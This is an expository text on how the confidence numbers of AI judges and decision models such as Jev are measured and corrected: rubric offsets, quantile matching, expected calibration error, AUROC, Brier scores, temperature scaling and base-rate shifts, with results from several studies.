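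Sometimes no level of a rubric fits. When crowd workers rated whether a chatbot recovers from its own errors, they answered "not applicable" in 29 of 125 ratings, mostly because the chatbot had made no error. When Jev was given the question as a Choice that included "not applicable", it assigned that option an average probability of 0.57, and more on dialogues where more workers had chosen it. In a Score question, that probability would have to go to levels that don't apply.

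A model may also spread its probability because it predicts that raters will disagree. As with yes/no questions, this depends on how the developer turned ratings into labels. If half the raters choose 0 and half choose 4, training on single ratings pushes the model towards putting half its probability on each. If the developer averages the ratings first, the label is 2, and training pushes the model towards certainty about a level that no rater chose. Averaging had some of this effect on FED-Turn's labels. Individual raters chose "somewhat" in 26.5% of their ratings, but it made up 32.6% of the labels after averaging and rounding.

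These causes can occur together, and the shape of the distribution only hints at which are present. Probability split between two neighbouring levels suggests a borderline item or overlapping level descriptions. Probability at both ends of the scale suggests a criterion that mixes separate qualities, or raters who fall into two groups.

### A narrow spread on the wrong level

A narrow spread shows that the model rated one description as a much better fit than the others. The raters may have read the same scale differently. A judge's scale offset is its average level minus the raters' average label, so a judge harsher than the raters has a negative offset.

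The largest offsets in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests come from ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Two trained raters graded each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary. On Choice questions about 258 of these essays, Jev's offset was −1.25 levels, with 86.1% of its verdicts below the label and 0.5% above it. Part of the gap comes from rounding, because in nearly half the cases the two ratings averaged to a half level and the researchers rounded up. Against the unrounded averages, Jev was still 1.01 levels too low.

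On one essay, both raters chose level 2 for grammar. Jev chose level 1 with a confidence of 0.95, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.96 under the Choice formula. The three LLM judges also chose level 1, and Gemini's explanation cited errors in nearly every clause. Level 1 describes errors "throughout" and level 2 "many" errors, but the rubric doesn't specify how many errors separate the two. Raters who had trained on learners' essays would know what is normal for such writers. The judges had only the descriptions and a remark that level 5 means "native-like facility".

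Jev ranked the essays much better than it assigned their levels. Its rank correlation with the raters' average was 0.481, about the same as the 0.483 between the two raters, though the comparison favours Jev because an average of two ratings is less noisy than one. Moving every verdict up by one level raised exact matches from 13.4% to 50.4%, close to the 51.4% rate at which the two raters matched each other.

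The offset depends on the combination of judge, scale and raters. Rao and Callison-Burch used the same scale to rate how engaging chatbot replies were in two collections of dialogues. Scores from Jev and the three LLM judges were 0.73 to 1.03 levels too low on PersonaChat, but only 0.01 to 0.31 too low on Topical-Chat. The raters gave the top level in 59.4% of their ratings on PersonaChat and 34.7% on Topical-Chat, so they may have judged each reply against others in the same collection.

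The researchers call this account exploratory, because they inferred the raters' habits from the judges' errors and never changed the descriptions to test it. A shared reluctance to give high levels, or similar training data, could also produce negative offsets. The Decider is a further complication, because it read the same essay descriptions as Jev but its offset was only −0.46, and almost exactly zero when the researchers rounded the half-level labels down. Nothing Perplexity has disclosed about the Decider's training explains the difference.

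### Fitting the levels to human ratings

Moving every verdict up by one level is a crude correction, because different parts of the scale need different corrections. Jev's offset on ELLIPSE grew from −1.02 on the weakest essays to −1.63 on the strongest. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) adapts a classical method from educational testing that can vary the correction across the scale. Quantile matching maps each judge level to the human level at the same point in the ranking of all items.

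Suppose the manager has a set of replies that both the judge and human raters have scored:

| Share of replies at or below level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 10% | 40% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Raters | 2% | 10% | 40% | 80% | 100% |

The judge gave level 1 or lower to 40% of the replies. Counting up from the lowest level, the raters reached 40% at level 2, so the judge's 1 becomes a 2. By the same rule, 0 becomes 1, 2 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 4 stays 4.

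Subasic and colleagues also describe a version for full distributions over levels. It uses each item's distribution to calculate the judge's shares, then moves the probability on each level separately. If the table's shares came from such distributions, the clustered distribution would move from levels 1, 2 and 3 to levels 2, 3 and 4 and keep its shape. A reply with 0.96 on level 1 would then have 0.96 on level 2. The correction can therefore move a narrow distribution to the right place, but it doesn't widen it.

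To compare the judge's corrected scores with the raters', they use the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. They prefer it to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure that ignores the order of the levels. Suppose the raters give every reply a 2. One judge gives 10% of replies a 2 and the rest a 3, while another gives 10% a 2 and the rest a 0. The divergence of the raters' scores from the judge's is 2.30 in both cases, but the earth mover's distance is 0.9 for the first judge, whose errors are one level, and 1.8 for the second, whose errors are two. Like variance and unlike entropy, the earth mover's distance depends on how far apart the levels are.

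They tested 17 correction methods on five datasets with four LLM judges, and scored the results on a held-out 30% of the data. Fourteen methods improved significantly on the raw scores, and quantile matching had the best overall rank. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. This has to be so for quantile matching, because it never reverses the order of two scores. A judge that scores polite replies above useful ones will still do so after the correction, even if its levels are then distributed exactly like the raters'.

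The correction also holds only for the kind of material and raters that supplied the labels. For Jev's verdicts on how engaging a reply is, Rao and Callison-Burch found that a one-level shift raised exact matches from 16.9% to 69.5% on PersonaChat but lowered them from 55.6% to 47.2% on Topical-Chat. A manager who fits a correction on refund requests would need new labels before using it on complaints about rude employees.

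Other methods fit the distribution for each item instead of the overall shares. Subasic and colleagues cite Steindl and colleagues (2026), who train a model to match the spread of raters' labels on each item. Rao and Callison-Burch point to LLM-Rubric, a 2024 method by Hashemi and colleagues that maps a judge's answer distributions to each rater's labels. They didn't fit such a mapping themselves, but they note that it would absorb an offset. These methods can in principle learn that two raters read a scale differently, which no correction of the overall shares can do.

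*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) changes the rubric but not the judge's levels. It keeps only criteria that several LLM judges apply consistently. To score each criterion, it counts the outputs on which all judges agree, adds 1, and divides by the total number of outputs plus 2. If the judges agree on 17 of 20 outputs, the criterion scores 18/22, or 0.82. A criterion stays if its score exceeds a chosen threshold. On JudgmentBench, one of its test sets, this filter raised agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

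The filter should remove many criteria with vague or overlapping levels, since judges are likely to score them differently. It can't detect an offset that all the judges share. Chen and colleagues call consistent application necessary but not sufficient for experts to endorse a criterion. All the judges agreed with one another but disagreed with both raters on the learner's essay that got a confident level 1 for grammar. A criterion that produced only cases like this would pass the filter with the highest possible score.

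## How a confidence number is checked against measured accuracy

Suppose a rater decides that the reply about the double charge doesn't resolve the request. The model's verdict was wrong, but its 0.69 may still be sound, because a 69% chance of yes leaves a 31% chance of no. Checking whether the model's probabilities are sound takes many answers. Accuracy is measured for a model on a particular set of labelled items, so a single verdict has no accuracy, and the model's accuracy can change from one set to the next.

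### A table of 1,000 verdicts

To test the model's numbers, the manager has raters label 1,000 replies that the model has already judged, then groups the verdicts by confidence. Confidence here means the probability of the verdict, max(p, 1 − p). To keep the arithmetic short, the model in this example returned only three values:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
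| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| All (average 0.87) | 1,000 | 810 | 0.81 | 0.06 |

With perfect calibration, every gap would be zero. This model is overconfident at 0.95 and at 0.80. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps and weights each group by its share of the verdicts:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.06

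Here the ECE equals the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy because the model is not underconfident in any group. If it were overconfident in some groups and underconfident in others, average confidence could match overall accuracy even though the ECE was large.

Real models return hundreds of different values, so researchers sort them into bins, often ten of equal width. The choice of bins affects the ECE. Suppose 270 of the 300 verdicts at 0.80 had been right, instead of 210. With separate bins for 0.80 and 0.95, the ECE would still be 0.06, because the model's confidence would be 0.10 too low in the first bin and 0.05 too high in the second. With one bin for everything from 0.80 upwards, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.90, and the ECE would be 0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) complain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*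 that researchers rarely justify their bins.

Small groups also make measured accuracy less precise. With 100 verdicts, the 95% margin of error around an accuracy of 60% is about 10 percentage points either way, so the perfect match at 0.60 may be luck. For the 600 verdicts at 0.95, the margin is 2.4 points, which is too small to explain the 5-point gap.

The test also requires a number meant as a probability. Jev's rescaled confidence isn't one, so the manager would first have to convert it back to the probability of the verdict.

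### Zero calibration error and no information

A model could return the same 1,000 verdicts as before with a confidence of 0.81 on each. They would all fall into one group with an accuracy of 0.81, so the calibration error would be zero. The number wouldn't help find the 190 errors, because the right verdicts would have the same confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this case to explain why calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination, the ability of a number to rank right answers above wrong ones.

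The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The 810 right and 190 wrong verdicts in the table form 153,900 pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 78,600 of them, and 53,700 are ties, so

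AUROC = (78,600 + 0.5 × 53,700) / 153,900 = 0.685

A model that always returns 0.81 produces only ties and gets 0.5, the same as chance. A perfect ranking gets 1.

The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. For comparison, the bottom row of the table below uses the same verdicts but replaces each confidence value with the accuracy measured for its group.

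| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.95, 0.80, 0.60) | 0.06 | 0.685 | 0.1455 |
| Always 0.81 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1539 |
| Corrected (0.90, 0.70, 0.60) | 0 | 0.685 | 0.1410 |

The constant model has a better ECE than the original but the worst Brier score of the three, because treating all verdicts alike worsens its score more than perfect calibration improves it. The Brier score also depends heavily on how easy the items are. On a set where 99% of the verdicts are right, a model that always returns 0.99 gets a Brier score of about 0.01, even though its confidence number gives no indication of which verdicts are wrong. Brier scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same items.

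Which property matters depends on how the manager uses the number. Suppose a colleague has time to check 400 of the 1,000 replies. Checking the 400 with the lowest confidence would catch 130 of the 190 errors, while checking 400 at random would catch about 76. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so the original and corrected models do equally well. Suppose instead that the manager lets a reply through whenever the chance of an error is at most 5%. The original model gives 600 replies a confidence of 0.95, so the manager would let them through expecting 30 errors, when they actually contain 60.

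Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because it doesn't depend on whether the confidence numbers match measured accuracy. That holds for fixed limits such as the 5% rule, but AUROC is more relevant for a desk with a fixed number of hours for checking.

### A change in the mix of cases

Good calibration on one set of replies can disappear on another even if the model handles each kind of reply exactly as before. Suppose a model returns yes for 90% of the good replies (its sensitivity) and no for 90% of the bad ones (its specificity). The manager tested it on 1,000 replies of which half were good. Then a new team takes over the desk, and only a tenth of its replies are good:

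| | Half the replies are good | A tenth are good |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies with the verdict yes | 450 of 500 | 90 of 100 |
| Bad replies with the verdict yes | 50 of 500 | 90 of 900 |
| Share of yes verdicts that are right | 90% | 50% |
| Share of no verdicts that are right | 90% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

A yes used to be right nine times in ten and is now no better than a coin toss. The overall accuracy hides this, because the model's no verdicts have become more reliable while its yes verdicts have become less so. (The share of replies that pass is also off, at 18% instead of 10%.)

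If the manager knows both base rates, the shares of good replies before and after, he or she can correct the probabilities. The odds of yes are P(yes) divided by P(no). The odds that a reply is good have dropped from 1 to 1/9, so the manager divides the odds of every answer by 9. A P(yes) of 0.69 has odds of 2.23. Dividing by 9 gives odds of 0.25, or a probability of 0.20, so a reply the manager would have sent at the old desk is now probably bad.

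This correction works only if good and bad replies each still look the way they did before, and a new team may well make new kinds of mistakes. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison of image and text classifiers in which both accuracy and calibration got worse on changed data. A formula can't correct for that without fresh labels.

### Dividing the logits by one number

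Temperature scaling is the standard way to reduce overconfidence after training. It divides the logits by a number T before the softmax. To choose T, engineers try different values on labelled items that the network didn't train on and keep the one that gives the labels the highest probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made the method popular. It reported that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated, and that temperature scaling often corrected this better than more complicated methods.

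With two permitted answers, a probability of 0.95 means that the logits are 2.94 apart. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1.75 reduces the gap to 1.68, and the softmax then returns 0.84. The verdict doesn't change. For yes/no questions, the order of the confidence values doesn't change either. A wrong verdict that had a higher confidence than most right ones still does, so temperature scaling can't improve AUROC.

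Applying a temperature of 1.75 to the 1,000 verdicts turns 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 into 0.84, 0.69 and 0.56. The ECE falls from 0.06 to 0.04, but the model is now underconfident at every level. A temperature of 1.4 lowers the ECE further, to about 0.02. No single temperature removes the error entirely, because the top group needs 1.34, the middle group 1.64 and the bottom group 1. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes more flexible versions that use a separate temperature for each class or multiply the logits by a matrix. These have more numbers to fit, so they need more labels.

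Temperature scaling also can't correct for a new base rate. A P(yes) of 0.50 means the two logits are equal, so it stays at 0.50 at any temperature. At the desk where only a tenth of the replies are good, that 0.50 should become 0.10.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, tested a judge that works much like a decision model. It is a small classifier with 210 million parameters that reads a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and returns only the probability that the candidate is correct. They plotted these probabilities against measured accuracy and found them reasonably calibrated before scaling and almost perfectly calibrated after scaling with a temperature of 1.75. The task is favourable because the questions have definite answers and the judge is given the reference answer.

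### Similar confidence on easy and hard questions

Buyers can seldom look up how well calibrated a language model is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no measurement of calibration. They describe their review as illustrative rather than exhaustive. Independent tests have mostly found that language models are overconfident.

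*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models as judges on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong. Each judge picked an answer and stated its confidence. GPT-4o was right on 49.7% of the pairs, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 39 percentage points. Its ECE was higher when its confidence was taken from ten repeated runs (47 points) or from its token probabilities (45 points). Qwen3-235B had the lowest ECE of the judges, at 12 points, and was right on 77.4% of the pairs.

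Some of these accuracies are strange. Mistral-Nemo was right on only 20% of the pairs, while random guessing would give 50%. The scoring probably also counts something besides wrong choices as errors, perhaps choices that change when the two answers swap places. If so, part of the measured overconfidence comes from the scoring rule, and the exact errors for the weaker judges are not very reliable.

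For 13 of the 14 judges, accuracy and calibration error add up to between 82 and 95 points. If a judge is overconfident at every level, this sum equals its average stated confidence. The judges therefore seem to have stated roughly the same average confidence, even though some were right on three quarters of the pairs and others on one fifth. Their calibration errors thus mostly reflect how difficult the pairs were for them.

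In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI found something similar in models that answer questions instead of judging answers. They tested the models on Humanity's Last Exam, which is extremely hard, and GSM8K, a set of simple maths problems. To calculate calibration error, they squared the gaps, averaged them and took the square root, so large gaps count for more. On the hard set, they also calculated the error each model would have had if its confidence were a random number from 0 to 100.

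| Model | Accuracy, hard set | Error, hard set | Error with random confidence | Accuracy, easy set | Error, easy set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 36 | 96.7% | 24 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 57 | 39 | 96.9% | 3 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 45 | 96.4% | 4 |

o1 has by far the largest calibration error on the hard set and one of the smallest on the easy set. Its average stated confidence was 93% on the hard questions, where its accuracy was 8%, and 100% on the easy ones, where its accuracy was 96%. A test using only simple maths would have made o1 look well calibrated.

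o3's error of 34 was far below o1's 83 but only slightly below the 36 that random numbers would have scored. o3's stated confidence values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 100, and Han and colleagues saw no clear relation between them and its accuracy. On the easy questions, o3 was underconfident. When the researchers also asked it to explain its confidence, its error on those questions fell from 24 to 9, although it didn't provide the explanation. These models are old by now, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but comparing a model's confidence with random or constant values remains an easy test.

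*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, describes a linear probe trained to estimate the probability that a judge's verdict is right. The probe is a formula that converts a weighted sum of the network's internal values at the judge's last token into that probability, using the weights that gave the lowest Brier score on labelled pairs. For one judge, based on Qwen 32B, the probe had an ECE of 0.059 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.107 for the confidence the judge stated in writing. On RewardBench the probe did worse, with an ECE of 0.106 compared with 0.027 for stated confidence. The difficulty of the set also explains this apparent failure, since RewardBench is easier.

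Radharapu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the high accuracy on RewardBench, which makes habitually overconfident methods look well calibrated. Their probe gives lower confidence numbers, which are too low on easy pairs. It gave fewer verdicts high confidence, but a larger share of those were right. This suits uses in which a confident error does serious harm. The probe takes about a tenth of the computation needed to run the judge ten times, but it requires access to the network's internal values, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

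### Token probabilities or stated confidence

Studies disagree about whether a language model's token probabilities or its stated confidence are the better guide to its accuracy. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared them on 490 pairs of answers, A and B. One method took the probability that the judge would choose A from its token probabilities. Another asked the judge for the probability that A was better. Landesberg sorted each method's probabilities into five bins and compared the average in each bin with how often A actually won.

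The average gap between the probability and A's win rate was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for elicited ones. In the highest bin, the token probabilities averaged 0.98, but A won only 61% of the time. The elicited probabilities there averaged 0.88, and A won 76% of the time. Unlike expected calibration error (ECE), these averages count every bin equally, however few pairs it contains. Most token probabilities were below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37, so weighting the bins by size would probably increase their average gap. The elicited probabilities were also poorly calibrated between 0.6 and 0.8, where they averaged 0.69 but A won only 46% of the time.

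Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, to answer 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave the letter of its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers recorded the token probability of the letter. Stated confidence was almost always above 80 and in multiples of five. Its AUROC ranged from about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.7 to 0.87 for token probabilities.

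Llama 3.1-70b illustrates the difference. Among answers with a token probability above the best cut-off, 96% were right, compared with 59% of those below it. With stated confidence, the two shares were 82% and 58%. (The researchers chose each cut-off on the same questions, which flatters both methods a little.)

The two findings are compatible because Landesberg measured calibration, while AUROC measures discrimination. Token probabilities can all be far too high and still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The medical study also measured calibration, where token probabilities had a less consistent advantage. They had lower Brier scores than stated confidence for all nine models, but stated confidence had a smaller calibration error for a few of the larger models.

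Other conflicts remain even when studies use the same measure. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), stated confidence beat token probabilities by almost 4 percentage points of AUROC. However, the models kept stating the same few numbers. The five most common values made up 92% of all answers, so most comparisons between answers were likely to end in ties. To address this, the paper averages the numbers a model might write, weighted by the token probabilities of their digits. If a model is equally likely to write 80 or 90, the confidence becomes 85. This reduced the share of the five most common values to 1% and raised AUROC by another 0.9 points.

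One reason for the remaining conflicts is that the token probability of an answer depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers, stated confidence and labels fixed, and changed only the prompt placed before the answer when they measured token probabilities. They tested five small open models on four sets of questions. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. The change of prompt clearly reversed which method did better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Bentegeac and colleagues also took their probabilities from the response that contained the answer, so their result fits this pattern.

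The average ECE of the token probabilities was almost the same after both prompts, at 0.309 and 0.308. But the probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and always too high on average after the original prompt. ECE can't distinguish these cases because it counts a gap in either direction as the same error. A manager needs to know the direction, because a cut-off holds back too many good replies when the probabilities are too low and lets too many bad ones through when they are too high.

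Token probabilities can also fail to rank right verdicts above wrong ones. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that judges which return their verdicts in a structured data format often give them probabilities above 0.999, so safe and doubtful verdicts are hard to tell apart. For three judges from the Qwen3.5 family, AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.49, which means that wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones. Temperature scaling would not change that order. Qi and colleagues instead calculate confidence from the steps of the judge's written assessment, for example from whether the individual checks agree with the final verdict. This raised AUROC for the Qwen3.5 judges to between 0.56 and 0.70, which is better than chance but would still leave many errors among the confident verdicts. The method also cannot be used with a decision model, which writes no assessment.

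### What the labels are worth

The medical questions have official answers, but on a question of judgement the share of yes labels depends on how many raters vote on each reply. In the earlier example, 69% of all raters would say yes to each reply. A model that returns 0.69 for each is perfectly calibrated against labels from single raters, and no other model has a higher expected accuracy.

The same numbers look underconfident by 0.08 when checked against the majority vote of three raters, and by about 0.31 when checked against the majority vote of several hundred. A calibration error for a question of judgement therefore means little unless the manager also knows how many raters' votes decided each label.

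Careless labels have the opposite effect and make a model look overconfident. Suppose 95% of the verdicts at 0.95 are truly right, but one label in 18 is wrong, at random. A right verdict then fails to match its label whenever the label is wrong, and a wrong verdict matches by accident. The measured accuracy is

0.95 × 17/18 + 0.05 × 1/18 = 0.90

This equals the accuracy of the top group in the table of 1,000 verdicts. The manager would do well to have a second rater check the 60 supposed errors in that group before scaling down the model's confidence. The same share of wrong labels would lower the accuracy of the group at 0.80 only to 0.77, so wrong labels can't fully explain the measured 0.70.

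Because raters are expensive, many researchers use another model's answers as labels. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did this to train and test their judge. Nvidia's language model Nemotron-Super-v1.5 labelled about a million training examples. To check the model, 11 people produced 3,212 annotations, 97.5% of which agreed with it. Of the 80 disagreements, the researchers judged that about a third could reasonably be decided either way and that in 19% the human had misread something.

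They give a formula for estimating accuracy against human labels. With A as the accuracy against the model's labels and ρ as the rate at which model and human labels agree, the estimate is

Aρ + (1 − A)(1 − ρ)

The researchers' judge matched 97.7% of Nemotron's labels on multiple-choice questions. Given a 97.5% agreement rate between Nemotron and human labels, they estimate that the judge matches human labels 95.3% of the time. The formula assumes that the judge is no more likely to agree with Nemotron when Nemotron is right than when it is wrong. The researchers consider this assumption consistent with their data, but a judge that learned from Nemotron's labels may have learned its mistakes too.

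With an agreement rate this high, accuracy would be only slightly lower if the assumption were wrong. Even if the judge had copied all of Nemotron's errors, its accuracy against human labels would be 95.2%. Model labels are riskier on questions of judgement. Suppose the manager uses a large language model to label replies, and raters agree with those labels only 80% of the time. A decision model that matches 95% of the labels could then match the raters on between 75% and 85% of the replies. If both models are biased towards polite replies over useful ones, agreement with the raters will be near the lower end, and the confidence numbers can still look perfectly calibrated because the test uses labels with the same bias.

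## How well the confidence of decision models tracks their errors

According to @IT's *ハルシネーション排除、最大200倍高速*, a Japanese trade-press report, TypeSafe's launch tests for Jev also used other models' answers as the standard. The reference probability was the average of two large language models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. A developer who writes as paddo (2026) notes in *The Thirty-Cent Judge* that the tests measured agreement with those two models, not correctness.

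TypeSafe promises calibration as well as agreement. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) spelled out RLCD as "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" and wrote that Jev "can't" hallucinate. This is true only in the sense that Jev always returns a permitted answer, which can still be wrong, as Tom's Hardware notes in *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*. On 19 September, four days after the release, paddo found no published curve or paper supporting the calibration claim. paddo then ran Jev on 9,081 doubtful product matches, read 50 of the verdicts and judged 48 of them sound, but concedes that 50 cases can't show whether verdicts given a confidence of 0.85 are right 85% of the time.

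Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that no vendor could guarantee calibrated probabilities for every customer, because calibration depends on the mix of cases, which differs between companies. He advises developers to treat the numbers as scores and recalibrate them on their own labeled data. His argument rules out a general guarantee, but Jev's probabilities may still be close to right for a particular kind of text, which only a test on labeled examples can establish.

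### Nine panels of human judgements

Rao and Callison-Burch ran such tests on nine panels from seven public benchmarks with human labels. A panel is a sample of items of one kind, such as essays, with the criteria for judging them. Each judge answered 5,003 questions, each about one item and one criterion. Two panels have only yes/no criteria, and the other seven mostly have criteria with three to five ordered levels.

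The researchers compared Jev and Perplexity's Decider with three LLM judges from their vendors' cheaper tiers: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five models got the same criterion texts, with no examples and no tuning. The human raters had worked from each benchmark's own instructions, which sometimes differed from these texts. The table shows how often each judge matched the label exactly, in percent, with Choice questions for the two decision models:

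| Panel | Jev | Decider | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem: chemistry answers (yes/no) | 81.0 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 79.2 |
| HealthBench: chatbot replies on health (yes/no) | 77.1 | 75.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 76.4 |
| ELLIPSE: learners' essays | 13.4 | 47.1 | 14.1 | 29.8 | 15.0 |
| FED-Turn: single chatbot replies | 56.2 | 50.1 | 57.7 | 60.6 | 59.5 |
| FED-Dialogue: whole dialogues | 48.6 | 41.1 | 46.7 | 56.9 | 46.9 |
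| HelpSteer2: assistant replies | 48.6 | 63.1 | 39.2 | 54.6 | 46.8 |
| LFQA: long answers to questions | 68.7 | 69.5 | 71.6 | 67.4 | 65.0 |
| Topical-Chat: dialogue replies | 62.0 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 58.8 |
| PersonaChat: dialogue replies | 56.4 | 57.8 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 57.8 |

Each decision model was compared with three LLM judges on nine panels, making 27 comparisons. Jev was significantly more accurate in four, three of them on the yes/no panels, and significantly less accurate in another four, all on panels with ordered levels. In eight of the remaining 19, the gap was within five points, and in the other 11 the data are too sparse to tell. The Decider led in eight comparisons and trailed in five. Its lead on HelpSteer2 is somewhat suspect because Perplexity trained it on labels from that collection. No other judge on HelpSteer2 reached the 60.0% accuracy of always picking the most common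 level.

Jev's 13.4% on the essays is mostly due to its scale being offset by more than one level. The researchers also had the LLM judges read whole rubrics at once or reason for longer, or replaced them with more expensive models from the same vendors. These changes affected the numbers somewhat but not the overall pattern.

### Where the probabilities matched the labels

Rao and Callison-Burch measured calibration only on the two yes/no panels. Jev's expected calibration error ranged from 0.056 to 0.096, depending on the panel and the type of question. The Decider's was 0.084 on the chemistry answers and 0.148 on the health replies. On the health replies it was overconfident, with low probabilities of yes that were too low and high ones that were too high.

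A question with many options gave a less favourable result. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, had Jev sort customers' messages into 77 categories. Of the answers with a confidence of 1.0, 97.5% were right. Of those between 0.6 and 0.7, only 44% were right, whereas well-calibrated confidence would have meant about two in three. It hardly matters whether one uses Jev's rescaled confidence or its highest probability here, because with 77 options the two are nearly equal. Fitting one temperature on 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by only a third.

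Abnormal, an email security company, tested 40 models on 1,985 emails it had generated to resemble hard cases from its own work, both attacks and harmless messages that look like attacks. Jev was the best calibrated, and OpenAI's Decisions API was also among the best. Large LLMs that had to write out a probability for every option ranked in the middle, and small open decision models ranked last. A model can therefore return probabilities over fixed options and still be poorly calibrated. Abnormal's data is private, so outsiders can't repeat the test, but the company doesn't sell any of the models that did well.

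Jev was well calibrated but was not the best detector. Abnormal removes emails from the inbox when a model flags them as attacks, so it needs a precision of about 99%, meaning that 99 of 100 flagged emails are attacks. At that precision, most models caught only a small fraction of the attacks. The Decisions API caught notably more, while Jev was competitive only on price.

The company then trained one of the small open models on 60,000 labelled examples for about $200. The model's calibration went from among the worst to among the best, and the share of attacks it caught at 99% precision rose from 7% to 66%. But its score for naming the type of attack, a question missing from the training examples, fell from 68 to 37. A developer who recalibrates a model by training it further should therefore retest it on every question, including those the training didn't cover.

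These precision figures apply only if half of all mail is attacks, far above the real share. If one email in 100 were an attack and the model's error rates for attacks and for legitimate email stayed the same, precision at the same cut-off would be 50%.

The strongest evidence for the reliability of Jev's high probabilities is second-hand. Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence* reports one engineer's test on 1,105 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of hidden instructions meant to hijack software agents. Jev gave its verdict a probability of at least 0.90 in 41.1% of the cases (about 454), and all of those verdicts were right. The true error rate for such verdicts could still be as high as 0.7%.

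### Where confidence ranked the errors

On the seven panels with ordered levels, Rao and Callison-Burch tested only whether wrong verdicts had lower confidence than right ones. The table compares Jev's accuracy on all its verdicts with its accuracy on the quarter with the highest confidence. (Some figures are higher than in the table above because they include a few yes/no criteria.)

| Panel | All verdicts | Most confident quarter | AUROC |
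|---|---|---|---|
| LFQA | 68.7% | 88.9% | 0.70 |
| FED-Turn | 61.5% | 78.0% | 0.70 |
| HelpSteer2 | 48.6% | 60.2% | 0.64 |
| Topical-Chat | 67.5% | 82.2% | 0.64 |
| PersonaChat | 70.2% | 80.0% | 0.63 |
| FED-Dialogue | 51.9% | 55.2% | 0.57 |
| ELLIPSE | 13.4% | 14.5% | 0.49 |

On most panels, a manager could use the confidence to decide which verdicts to check first. The Decider's AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.78 on the six panels other than ELLIPSE. But at least a fifth of the most confident verdicts were wrong on every panel except LFQA and Topical-Chat, and the share on Topical-Chat was only slightly below a fifth.

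On the essays, Jev's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing wrong verdicts from right ones. It was also unrelated to the size of the errors, with a correlation of −0.03 between confidence and distance from the label over 1,548 verdicts. Confidence was about as high for verdicts two levels off as for those that were exactly right. The Decider was far more accurate on the essays, but its confidence was also little better than chance at identifying errors, with an AUROC of 0.52.

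Confidence can look moderately useful across a whole panel of criteria even when it is useless on one of them. On PersonaChat, Jev judged how engaging each of 59 replies was and got 83.1% of them wrong at a mean confidence of 0.72, which corresponds to a mean probability of about 0.79. The error rate was between 81% and 86% at every level of confidence. On the panel's other four criteria, it fell from 52.2% among the least confident verdicts to 2.8% among the most confident.

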